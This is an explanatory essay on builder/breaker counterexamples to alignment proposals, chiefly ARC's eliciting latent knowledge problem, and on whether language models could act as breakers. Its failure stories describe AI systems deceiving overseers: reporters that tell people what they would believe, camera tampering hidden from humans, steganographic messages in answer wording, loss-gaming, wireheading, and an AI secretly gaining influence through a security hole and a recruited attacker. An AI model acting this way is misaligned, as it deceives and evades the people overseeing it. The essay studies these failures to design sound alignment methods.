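# Using language models to find counterexamples to AI alignment proposals

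## What is a breaker asked to do?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their builders intend. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the theorist Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. An alignment proposal describes a method for making an AI aligned, usually a way of training it or of overseeing it while it works. A crude example is to train the model on answers that human raters approve of.

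Researchers can test some alignment proposals with experiments. Others concern AI systems more capable than any available to test, and a failure in such a system might do serious harm before anyone noticed. So theorists attack these proposals on paper first, and some organise the attack as a game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a case in which it fails. The builder then has to repair the method, drop it, or show that the case is inconsistent. One person can play both parts.

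A breaker is asked to produce a counterexample to a proposed alignment method. A counterexample consists of a test case and a bad behaviour that the method would produce in that case. The test case is a hypothetical way the world could be, with details only where they bear on whether the method works. In conversation, a counterexample usually takes the form of a failure story, a step-by-step account of how the proposal leads to a bad outcome. Language models can write failure stories on request, but whether they could do the breaker's job depends on what it involves. The best-documented example of the job comes from a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

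### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and mechanical controls that protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the controls, so an AI works them.

The AI's central component is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. Humans judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast footage the second model predicts humans will say looks good.

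People can follow some action sequences, but many are far too complicated, and for those they can judge the outcome only from the camera footage. The footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe on its pedestal, a convincing fake has replaced it, or somebody has tampered with the camera. The search therefore doesn't favor plans that protect the diamond over plans that only keep the footage looking right. It can select a deceptive plan even if nobody built the AI to deceive, because making the footage look right is sometimes easier than protecting the diamond.

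Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other, but they don't want to depend on this. Extra sensors may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and the owner would be buying them to protect the diamond from its own guard. Another option is to refuse to build AI systems that choose plans by their predicted results when people can't understand the plans. But such systems may turn out to be very effective, in which case someone will probably build them anyway.

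"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" prefers a remedy that draws on what the predictor already knows. If the predictor can accurately forecast what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, its computation must take the tampering into account. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the theft, although the theft never appears on screen. The paper doesn't formally define knowledge, and argues that it doesn't need to as long as the failures under discussion are blatant. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

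The reporter is a second output added to the predictor. It shares the predictor's computation about the situation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the owner could trust the answers, the rest would be fairly easy, because a "no" would be reason enough to reject a plan even if the owner didn't understand how it worked.

### One round of the game

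The builder and breaker work on the remaining difficulty, which is how to train a trustworthy reporter. Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope training would produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
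5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. They can ask for more details until an inconsistency shows, or argue that training would produce the desired reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument at step 5, the breaker must find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, though, the builder often gets a chance to revise the reporter described at step 3 first, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad reporter.

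The first round concerns the baseline, the strategy most people would try first. The builder lets a weak AI run the vault, so that people can understand everything that happens. The weak AI may even attempt some tampering, as long as it is clumsy and obvious. People answer questions about these episodes, and the builder trains the reporter on their answers, hoping it will also answer honestly about episodes too complicated for people to understand. This hope is reasonable because the predictor has already worked out what is happening, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer a question.

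For the test case, the breaker has to give some account of how the predictor works internally. The breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with one Bayes net and humans with a different one. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows marking which variables depend on which. It can be used to compute how likely each possible state of affairs is, given what has been observed. The human network might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have no such variable, and instead have one for every point in space, recording what is at that point.

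At step 3 the builder describes the reporter they want, the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human terms. In the example, it looks through the points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human categories that location falls under. In announcing the work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described learning this kind of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The mapping is easy to write down for the diamond, but the later rounds depend on ontology mismatch, where the AI's model has no parts that correspond simply to human concepts.

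In step 4, the breaker's bad reporter is the human simulator. It uses only the footage and the actions, ignoring the rest of what the predictor has worked out. It then reasons from that evidence as a human would and gives the answer a person would believe. In the weak AI's episodes, people understand everything that happens, so their beliefs are correct and the human simulator agrees with the direct translator. But if a clever plan removes the diamond without changing the footage, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still in the room.

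At step 5, the builder would naturally object that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they don't think this saves the strategy. The test case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so under their rules the strategy has to work in it, however unlikely it is. They also think it would be strange for a reporter to handle a messy predictor but fail with a simple one. The breaker chose the Bayes net for this round, and the rules don't require it. If a builder found a strategy that handled it, the breaker could propose a messier predictor.

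### Why training cannot tell the two reporters apart

Suppose the builder collects 1,000 questions with human answers and adds one to a reporter's loss, the quantity training is meant to minimize, each time it disagrees with the human. If the humans answered all 1,000 correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both have a loss of zero, so the data don't favor either one.

Now suppose the humans answered 10 of the 1,000 questions incorrectly. The direct translator gives the true answers to those 10, so it disagrees with the humans on each and has a loss of 10, or 1%. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and has a loss of zero, so training now favours the wrong reporter.

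The same thing holds in general. Write h(q) for the human's answer to question q, and t(q) for the direct translator's. The loss of any reporter is the share of training questions on which its answer differs from h(q). The human simulator's answer simply is h(q), so its loss is zero whatever the humans believe. The direct translator's loss is the share of questions on which t(q) and h(q) differ, which can equal zero but can never fall below it. A tie is the best result the direct translator can hope for from this kind of data. (The argument idealises a little, since a real simulator would imitate humans imperfectly and a real predictor would sometimes be mistaken.)

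In a tie, the outcome depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Nobody knows in advance which reporter that tendency would favour, and Christiano and colleagues regard the possibility of the wrong one as enough to defeat the baseline. They mostly set human error aside, partly because a strong enough bias towards honesty would tolerate some errors. Suppose the bias favours the direct translator by the equivalent of half a percentage point of loss. Three human errors in 1,000 would add 0.3 points to the translator's loss and leave it ahead, while ten would add a full point and put the simulator ahead. Human errors can also be reduced, for example by applying a loss only where a human is confident that another answer is better, or by training an AI critic to point out how the human might have gone wrong.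 Neither method breaks the tie, so Christiano and colleagues work on the tie first.

A small version of the problem has turned up in ordinary language models. In an example from *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a weaker model, asked what happens if you break a mirror, replied that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one replied that you get seven years of bad luck. The more advanced model had got better at producing what people tend to write. The example falls short of ELK because nobody had shown that the more advanced model knew better. Researchers still use the distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls the gap empirical rather than purely theoretical, citing work in which models could estimate whether their own answers were correct and work that recovered truth-related information from a model's internal activity without supervision.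 That is decent evidence that models hold knowledge they don't always express, but it bears much less on the breaker's claim that training on human answers could produce a human simulator.

### "Could" rather than "will"

The breaker in the baseline round claimed only that nothing in the proposal prevents training from producing the human simulator, not that training would produce it. People outside the field often miss this distinction. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task that the reward stands for. The argument is that a reward signal cannot rule out wireheading, because feedback consistent with the lesson people meant to teach is also consistent with "do whatever makes the feedback come out well". A newcomer to the alignment literature could mistake this for a confident prediction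 that wireheading will happen. The human simulator is the same kind of problem, and the pattern is common enough that any robust plan has to deal with it.

The same essay gives the breaker two tasks. One is to show that an assumption behind the proposal is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The other is to find a gap in the argument, a case in which every assumption holds but the outcome is still bad. The essay treats the game as cooperative, since both players want a plan that works. A helpful breaker therefore attacks the core of a proposal with a counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the only objection left is a fiddly technical one, that is a fairly good sign for the builder.

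Christiano and colleagues play in much the same way. The builder usually starts with a loose idea, such as collecting human answers only where the humans are confident, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy of that kind at once. If the breaker finds this hard, the builder fills in details, which makes the breaker's task easier because there is more to attack. Both sides leave a lot vague, much as mathematicians leave a proof informal when they expect that they could formalise it, but either player can ask for the missing details.

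### The case for assuming the worst

Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) gives the fullest defence of rejecting a proposal because of one unlikely scenario. It describes his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The failure that concerns him most is what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects an algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. Uncompetitive means roughly that safety adds so much overhead that developers who skip it would pull ahead. A breaker can therefore attack a method's competitiveness as well as its safety.

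Paul Christiano gives three reasons why requiring a method to always work could make research easier. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often quicker than working out how it behaves in practice, so researchers can revise their ideas faster. They can also spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, because the method must work there too. And a method that meets this standard has a good chance of working in the future, even though nobody knows what AI will look like or how fast it will advance. Eliciting Latent Knowledge also argues that a method that suits AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to find another.

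Cryptographers reason in a similar way. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* notes that the inventors of public-key cryptography assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message. Most messages have no such eavesdropper, but a scheme that is secure against one is also secure against weaker threats. The essay distinguishes this reason for assuming the worst from others that people tend to confuse with it, such as the belief that an intelligent adversary really is searching for one's mistakes. If a builder complains that a test case is far-fetched, someone who believes in the adversary should insist that the bad event will probably happen. Someone who assumes the worst as a problem-solving device can agree that it probably won't and still ask for a solution. Christiano's argument is mostly of the second kind. A reader's comment on the essay adds that the worst case is often radically easier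 to think about than realistic cases, and that about the only simpler assumption is that the problem never comes up.

It is uncertain whether any proposal can meet the standard. In 2021 Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He said this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". His main argument was that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in a solution or a clear picture of why there is none. He acknowledged a weakness in this comparison, since those fields state their problems precisely and nobody has a precise definition of a "plausible story". For ELK alone, he separately gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, though his co-authors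 held different views.

He would count two outcomes as success. In the better one, the alternation ends with a precise algorithm for which he still can't tell any failure story, and the next step is to implement it and see how it behaves. In the other, he has many failure stories about particular algorithms and no new algorithms to try, and he unifies the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He would value that account because it would locate the difficulty and point to the extra assumptions about the world that any working method would need. Either way, he expects that there will eventually be far more practical work than theory. He put the chance that no big theoretical insight is coming at around 50%, so he wanted experiments to go on in parallel.

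### Why a language model might suit the role

Some features of the breaker's work seem to suit a language model. The output is short, and the baseline counterexample, with its two networks and two reporters, fits in a few paragraphs. The rules are also short, and people have learned them from a written description. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* introduced ARC's problem with only a brief summary of the diamond, the robber and the cameras when it invited readers to enter a contest with cash prizes.

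Language models are attractive as breakers mainly because a proposal judged by the worst-case standard has to survive every plausible failure story, so a single valid one defeats it. A breaker can therefore be wrong most of the time and still succeed if it makes enough attempts, and a language model can make many with very little time and money. Colleagues would soon stop listening to a human theorist who was wrong that often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes 200 failure stories against a proposal and each has a 2% chance of being valid. On average, four would defeat the proposal, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least one valid story would be about 98%.

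Most of the work is in picking the four stories out of the 200, which takes a person fifty hours at fifteen minutes a story. A model's attempts are also unlikely to be independent. A model that has learned the published literature might apply the human simulator to one proposal after another, so its 200 stories could all be the same story reworded.

AI systems already do some alignment research, but the results are easier to check than a breaker's. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the faults, including on a held-out benchmark and in larger models, and starting the agents from human-written ideas didn't improve their results. These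 agents were doing the builder's work, and they could measure how well each attempt had done. A breaker attacking a proposal on paper usually has only an argument that somebody must judge. Persistence may not make up for the lack of a score. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models repeatedly attacked and repaired analyses of concepts, and longer play produced longer analyses but not necessarily better ones.

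## What do counterexamples to alignment proposals look like?

The baseline strategy failed because the human simulator matched every label the human observers gave. The builder's natural next move is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. Christiano and colleagues try this in three proposals, and the breaker has to add something to the test case in response to each one.

### Labels from people who know more

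In the simplest version, a trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool the other people watching. The operator then labels the episode, because they know what they did. Suppose a person could eventually think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator comes up with numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer gets this episode wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so the training data now distinguishes the two.

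The breaker replies with a more diligent human simulator. The operator's plan used only ideas that the observer could have followed if someone had explained them, so a reporter that reasoned perfectly with human concepts would check all hundred vulnerabilities and notice number 9. Perfect reasoning is infeasible (it would include working out the contents of encrypted messages), so the breaker's reporter just reasons as well as it can from the predicted footage. This is enough that no episode in the training set favours the direct translator any more. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it had probably identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that reasons well with human concepts can identify it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator would also answer wrongly.

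To turn this into a harmful failure, the breaker assumes that the predictor knows things missing from the human model of the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the vault's memory by exploiting physical facts about transistors that people don't understand. No operator could plan such an attack, so no label would expose the difference between the reporters. If the vault's AI later carried out the attack, the direct translator would report the tampering, but the diligent simulator would not.

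If the problem is that the human operator knows too little, the builder can propose having AI assistants run experiments, suggest hypotheses and explain the results until the operator understands transistors well enough to plan the memory attack and label it correctly. Building trustworthy assistants is itself a research problem. The leading ideas break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check, and nobody has shown that they work at this scale. Christiano and colleagues assume that the builder has such assistants anyway, and look for a way the proposal still fails.

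In Christiano and colleagues' new test case, the available computation runs out before the humans catch up with the predictor, and the bad reporter makes the best inferences it can with the best concepts they have reached. This could happen because a competitive proposal can use only a little more computation than it would take to train the vault's AI with no safety measures. The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, while people learn through steps that they understand. There is no reason to expect both processes to need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. As an intuition, Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model might take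 far more computation to train.

A builder could win this round by showing that people with AI help can learn anything gradient descent can learn. But whenever the builder asks whether people could have discovered a given fact by a given experiment, the breaker can answer "no", and Christiano and colleagues don't see how the builder would show that those answers are contradictory.

Imitative generalisation, the third proposal, uses gradient descent to improve the human model directly. It searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net and scores each one by how well people would predict the footage if they adopted it, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. The operator then uses the highest-scoring network to run the vault and label the episodes. If the search is as efficient as the predictor's training, people no longer fall behind the predictor, and a reporter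 limited to what ordinary science could discover with the same resources would get some of the labels wrong.

The breaker's counterexample is ontology mismatch. Suppose the network that predicts best has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". The operator can then forecast the footage extremely well but doesn't know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room. It would be worse if the search kept the old variable names but changed their meaning without anybody noticing.

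Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in and the means to run it. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out that code, but once people had it, they might find which parts correspond to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. Nobody has explained how to recognise the right match for an arbitrary network, though, and a search for any mapping that gives plausible answers may return a human simulator.

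### A penalty on reading the end of the calculation

If labels can't separate the reporters, the builder can look at how they work. A regulariser adds a penalty to the loss for some feature of a model's structure. When two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training should produce the one with the smaller penalty.

One such penalty relies on the order in which the predictor calculates. The predictor works out what will happen in the room before it produces the footage. The human simulator needs the footage, but the direct translator needs only the variables that describe the diamond, which the predictor calculates earlier. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest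 of the calculation without penalty.

Suppose a robber tampers with the camera, steals the diamond, and leaves a fake screen that rips long after the robber has gone. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has modelled the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has modelled the rip, because the rip determines what a person watching would believe. The penalty therefore favours the direct translator.

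The breaker changes the robber's plan so that the robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it establishes that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. It then answers that the diamond is safe, which is wrong if the robber takes it.

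This counterexample works only if, in the test case, the predictor is so large that calculating each further variable takes a lot of computation, and what people will believe sometimes becomes predictable before the truth does. If the shortcut ever saves computation in training, training may select it. Christiano and colleagues still find the result encouraging, because the bad reporter now has to do something like direct translation internally and goes wrong only when the shortcut fails. They hope a later method could separate the translation from the shortcut.

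### A reporter that is useful to another AI

Outside researchers took up the builder's role when the Alignment Research Center invited proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* explains that many of them started from the observation that the human simulator discards everything the predictor knows beyond the footage.

The builder could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can do this without telling the truth, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. A better proposal is to reward answers that contain usable information. In the most common version, a separate model, the guesser, reads the reporter's answers and tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. The reporter scores well if the guesser succeeds. Randomly chosen stories shouldn't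 help, especially if the guesser has too little computing power to work out which numbers produced a story.

Researchers now use a similar arrangement on real models. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes Natural Language Autoencoders, in which one component turns a model's activations into text and another turns the text back into activations. This resemblance makes the breaker's objection less hypothetical than it was in 2022, though it doesn't show that the objection applies to these tools in practice.

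The objection is that the reporter can hide messages in its answers, a technique known as steganography. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "Yes, it's still on its pedestal" mean the same thing to a person, but the choice between them can give the guesser information about the predictor's state. If each answer has eight acceptable phrasings, it can carry three bits, so a thousand answers can carry three thousand bits. The reporter can also encode information by giving arbitrary answers to questions that the human can't settle. The Alignment Research Center thought these channels were available in essentially every case, so the counterexample needed no substantive new assumption.

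Builders tried to close the channels by removing the variation in wording or allowing only a few possible answers. They also required answers to different questions to fit together, so that the reporter couldn't invent each one separately. The breaker then supposes that the reporter hides the message in its choice of a complete and consistent story. For example, events on the far side of the moon have no bearing on the vault, so the reporter could say anything about them and use the details as a code.

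The builder can rule out irrelevant questions, but the footage also leaves relevant questions open, especially if someone could have tampered with the camera. Whether anyone did is one of those questions, so the reporter would give whichever answer best encoded the message. This version rests on a much stronger assumption, that a reporter can find a consistent story encoding the right message with a manageable amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that this may not be feasible in general, and its counterexamples are the cases where a reporter can do this.

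### A reporter whose answers change smoothly

Another proposal relies on a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second, which we can suppose is short enough to fall entirely between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened. The human simulator reports the theft on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it reports that the diamond is in the room.

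The builder can penalise such jumps. If two predictor states z and z′ are close, the penalty grows with the difference between the reporter's answers, r(z) and r(z′). The builder applies it only to questions whose answers people expect to change smoothly, such as where an object is.

The breaker replies that two states of the predictor can be close even if they represent very different situations. Suppose the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list, but it can mean that the diamond is gone. The direct translator's answer then has to change a lot when z changes only a little, so it is penalized for answering honestly.

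The builder might respond by training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for example by requiring the footage or the passage of time to change smoothly with z. But the world itself doesn't always change smoothly. A tiny change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it is a few seconds later, if it determines whether the ball clears a ledge. The Alignment Research Center hadn't found any definition of continuity that avoided this problem or made the direct translator smoother than the human simulator.

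### Nine features of a hard case

A single test case can combine all the assumptions behind these counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed nine features that make ELK especially hard. A new proposal had to work in a world with all nine, or come with an argument that some of them were impossible or couldn't occur together.

Three of the features make direct translation long to describe or slow to compute. The breaker can make the mismatch between the two Bayes nets as severe as it likes, so a description of the translation can be very long. The human net is simpler than the predictor's by an arbitrarily large margin. A single human variable can depend on a fixed fraction of the predictor's enormous net, so answering even one question takes a great deal of computation. These features defeat penalties on the reporter's description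 length or running time.

Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by fixed rules, to illustrate the resources a direct translator can need. Their predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a 13-cell object that moves in a straight line. To say where the object is, the direct translator needs to store its pattern of cells and match it against the grid, while the human simulator needs only the rule for how the object behaves. If the object had 13 million cells, the stored pattern would be a million times longer, but the rule would stay about the same length. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be both simpler and faster.

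Three more features keep the penalties on bad reporters low. First, the human simulator can easily reason well enough to match the direct translator on any question a human interrogator would think of, although the Alignment Research Center leaves open the possibility that a builder will invent harder questions. Second, what people will believe can become predictable before the truth does, as with the robber who rigs the camera. Third, the predictor's net, though huge, can have a shorter description than the human net. This is compatible with the human net being simpler, because a few rules can generate a very large structure, as the Game of Life's three rules do on a large grid.

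The predictor's short description matters because it defeats a penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator works with only one predictor and gives gibberish if somebody swaps in another. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with almost any predictor and incurs the penalty. The breaker therefore describes a simulator that stores a description of its own predictor, checks for a match, and gives nonsense answers if the check fails. This simulator works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty, and if the predictor has a short description, storing it adds very little complexity. Christiano and colleagues concede that a real predictor would also have to encode the starting state of the world, including a lot of human psychology, and they don't regard the point as completely settled.

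The remaining three features concern tampering. Some sequences of actions tamper with the sensors without anything looking suspicious to a person, even one with AI assistance. After the tampering, there may be no further action that can reveal it. Undetectable tampering may also have nothing recognisably in common with the detectable kind. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives the cases behind these features. In one, many tiny machines replace everything in the room with fakes. If somebody broke an egg to check, the machines could produce the sound of cracking and make a yolk.

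The builder might still hope that exposing sensor tampering is easier than making a normal state look suspicious. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. Simple tampering of 200 steps then takes only 10 steps to undo, which fits the builder's hope. But tampering of 3,100 steps takes 300 to undo, while an AI could make an untouched room look suspicious in 200 steps by tampering with it from scratch. The most heavily tampered room would therefore look the safest.

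The builder might hope that covert tampering begins with the same steps as some clumsy, visible attempt. As a counterexample, the breaker imagines an AI that first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions shuts the AI down, so there is no visible attempt for people to learn from.

### "Get what you train for"

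The nine features supply the test case. The Alignment Research Center describes a general tactic for finding a bad behaviour to go with it, called "get what you train for". If the builder proposes to train a model with a loss L, the breaker supposes that the model chooses its outputs to minimise L. The builder must then explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, perhaps because a regulariser penalises it, or show that the method is safe even if it does.

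Most of the bad reporters above come from this tactic. Training on human labels rewards agreeing with the labelers, so the breaker describes a reporter that predicts their labels. Training on the guesser's success rewards conveying information, so the breaker describes a hidden code. The tactic also works on proposals that seem to leave no room for dishonesty.

One contest proposal would let the predictor hand over part of its calculation to a system that reasons with human concepts. The reporter would translate the predictor's state into human terms, the system would work on it, and the reporter would translate the result back. The proposal assumes that the predictor gets useful help only if the translation is honest. The breaker's counterexample is a dishonest translation that would help the predictor more. The reporter could describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner that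 runs whatever calculation the predictor needs, and make the computer's output crucial to what happens next. The system would then spend its effort on that calculation, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the real room.

### Easy and hard counterexamples

Some counterexamples can be found just by reading the loss literally. If the loss rewards answers that vary, a model can score well by answering at random. It is almost as easy to find a counterexample to adding extra cameras whose readings the predictor never sees. The Alignment Research Center worries that a human simulator could work out that these cameras exist, predict their readings too, and say what a person would conclude from all the readings.

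Other counterexamples are easy to find for somebody who knows those from an earlier round. Several contest proposals penalised reporters for reading too many of the predictor's variables, rather than for reading variables that come late. The counterexample in which a robber rigs the camera works against these proposals with a small change, because a reporter may need fewer variables to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true.

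The continuity counterexample is harder to find this way. Minimising the penalty brings the breaker back to the human simulator, which jumps on the tenth attempt and so appears to lose. To win, the breaker has to think of another way the predictor might store its knowledge, in this case as a list of sentences, and the breaker can't get that idea from the loss.

In the hardest cases, a bad reporter clearly exists but may need more resources than the honest one. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which people look for odd patterns across many episodes. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that everything looks fine. In some episodes, the vault's AI repeatedly accesses one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this helps to corrupt the camera, so it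 assigns tampering a 49% probability in those episodes. People notice the memory access but don't see its significance, so they still put the chance at 1%.

In these episodes the footage looks safe about half the time. The human simulator treats a successful defence and tampering as equally likely explanations, so it reports each in about 25% of episodes and almost never reports both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of episodes. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of episodes and a successful defence in 1%, and its two reports are independent. A person could therefore penalise a reporter whose reports of the two events coincide less often than they would if they were independent.

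A bad reporter can start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the pattern disappears. The right direction to adjust them depends on whether people expect safe-looking footage too often or too rarely. Running the enormous predictor on many episodes would show which, but it could take as much computation as honest translation, and the bad reporter would then lose its advantage.

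The breaker gets around this problem by supposing a model of intermediate size, perhaps twice as large as the human model when the predictor is a trillion times as large. The bad reporter can use this model to find the humans' errors with little computation. The loss gives no hint of such a model, and the breaker has to compare three amounts of computation to see that it is needed. Christiano and colleagues call their general argument against consistency checks far from watertight, and think it quite possible that some check would give honest translation a large computational advantage.

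## How can a failure story be checked?

Nobody can build the SmartVault's predictor and see which reporter the training produces. A proof, a program or an experiment could test parts of some failure stories, but most rest on argument alone, so a reader has to judge whether the bad outcome follows. Christiano and colleagues judge their own counterexamples this way and give some rules for doing it.

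### When an answer counts as bad

To win a round of the ELK game, the breaker must show that the reporter gave a clearly bad answer that contradicted the model's latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues split this into three conditions.

1. The model understands the question.
2. The model's answer is unambiguously wrong.
3. The model knows that its answer is wrong.

The first condition is met if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. For example, if the model can predict whether people would still call the diamond "in the room" when it is in a locked drawer or a visitor's pocket, the breaker can rule out a misunderstanding as the cause of the wrong answer.

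The second condition usually requires a question about something concrete and easy to grasp. People only have to understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, not how the theft happened. The situation must also be a clear example of theft or tampering. If a robber quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, "the diamond is in the room" is plainly false. But if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there, so that answer isn't definitely wrong.

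The third condition is easiest to meet when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. If the predictor forecasts normal footage because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal, it very probably knows the real diamond is gone. If a trick fools the predictor too, the reporter's wrong answer doesn't count against the proposal, because the predictor has no knowledge of the trick to report.

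The human simulator easily meets all three conditions because it gives wrong answers even to simple questions that the predictor understands well. In harder cases it is less clear whether the conditions are met, because they rely on an informal idea of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues also can't say in general how a direct translator should convert the predictor's variables into human terms, or even why a correct conversion should exist. They avoid this problem by choosing test cases in which the right answer is obvious. They would already consider a proposal very promising if it survived all of those test cases and the only remaining objections were cases where its answer might be wrong.

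### Asking for more detail

The builder's main defence is to ask the breaker for missing details. If the answers conflict, the breaker loses the round. A counterexample may stay vague only if it could be made precise. If Christiano and colleagues found one that could not be, they would conclude that they had relied too much on their intuitions. They made the Game of Life example unusually precise.

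*My research methodology* gives an example of adding detail to a failure story about the real world. The proposal is to train an AI on human judgments of predicted video. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that secretly gains influence and uses it to make the cameras show a convincing fiction. The breaker can explain how the AI fools people. For example, it might change some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody understands, and send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The breaker can also explain why the fiction scores well. If the AI's job was to design a computing cluster, the attacker could corrupt the benchmarks that people use to estimate the cluster's performance. The builder can check each added detail against the rest of the story and against what people know about computers.

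The builder can also object that a simplification has removed something important. For example, Christiano and colleagues simplify human understanding by modeling it as a Bayes net. They say a builder could name a property of human learning that this model leaves out and demand a test case that includes it. A general complaint that real AI systems are messier is weaker. A method that breaks at a billion parameters in the simplified test case might last until a trillion in a real system, but it would still fail, and they want a method that works at any scale.

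A failure story can never be completely precise. Theoretical computer scientists looking for a hard case for an algorithm might also start with a vague one, such as a graph made of two dense clusters joined by two edges, but they can list every vertex and edge if anyone doubts it. Christiano concedes that this gives theorists a better basis than he has for judging what counts as a hard case. He thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because theorists rarely need to write out the whole graph, and the parts of a failure story that matter can sometimes be exact. For example, if the AI in the story reasons by logical deduction, the breaker can specify its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs.

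He also points out that modern cryptography began with stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. Formal definitions came later, such as semantic security, which requires that an encrypted message reveal essentially nothing about its contents to an eavesdropper. The comparison is encouraging, but alignment researchers haven't yet produced a formal definition of "plausible failure story".

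### A story that contradicted itself

Christiano has published an example of one of his own stories failing a check. The story describes how imitative generalisation, the proposal to search for a model of the world that people can adopt and use to make good predictions, could fail. In it, the AI learns a model that describes the world in terms of atoms, and it predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of. It also finds an easy way to read the training data off the simulation, perhaps from the state of the computer that stores the data, so it never has to learn which arrangements of atoms are people or diamonds.

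The search scores each candidate model M by how well it predicts the data D and how probable people find it. In its simplest form, the score is

log P(D | M) + log P(M).

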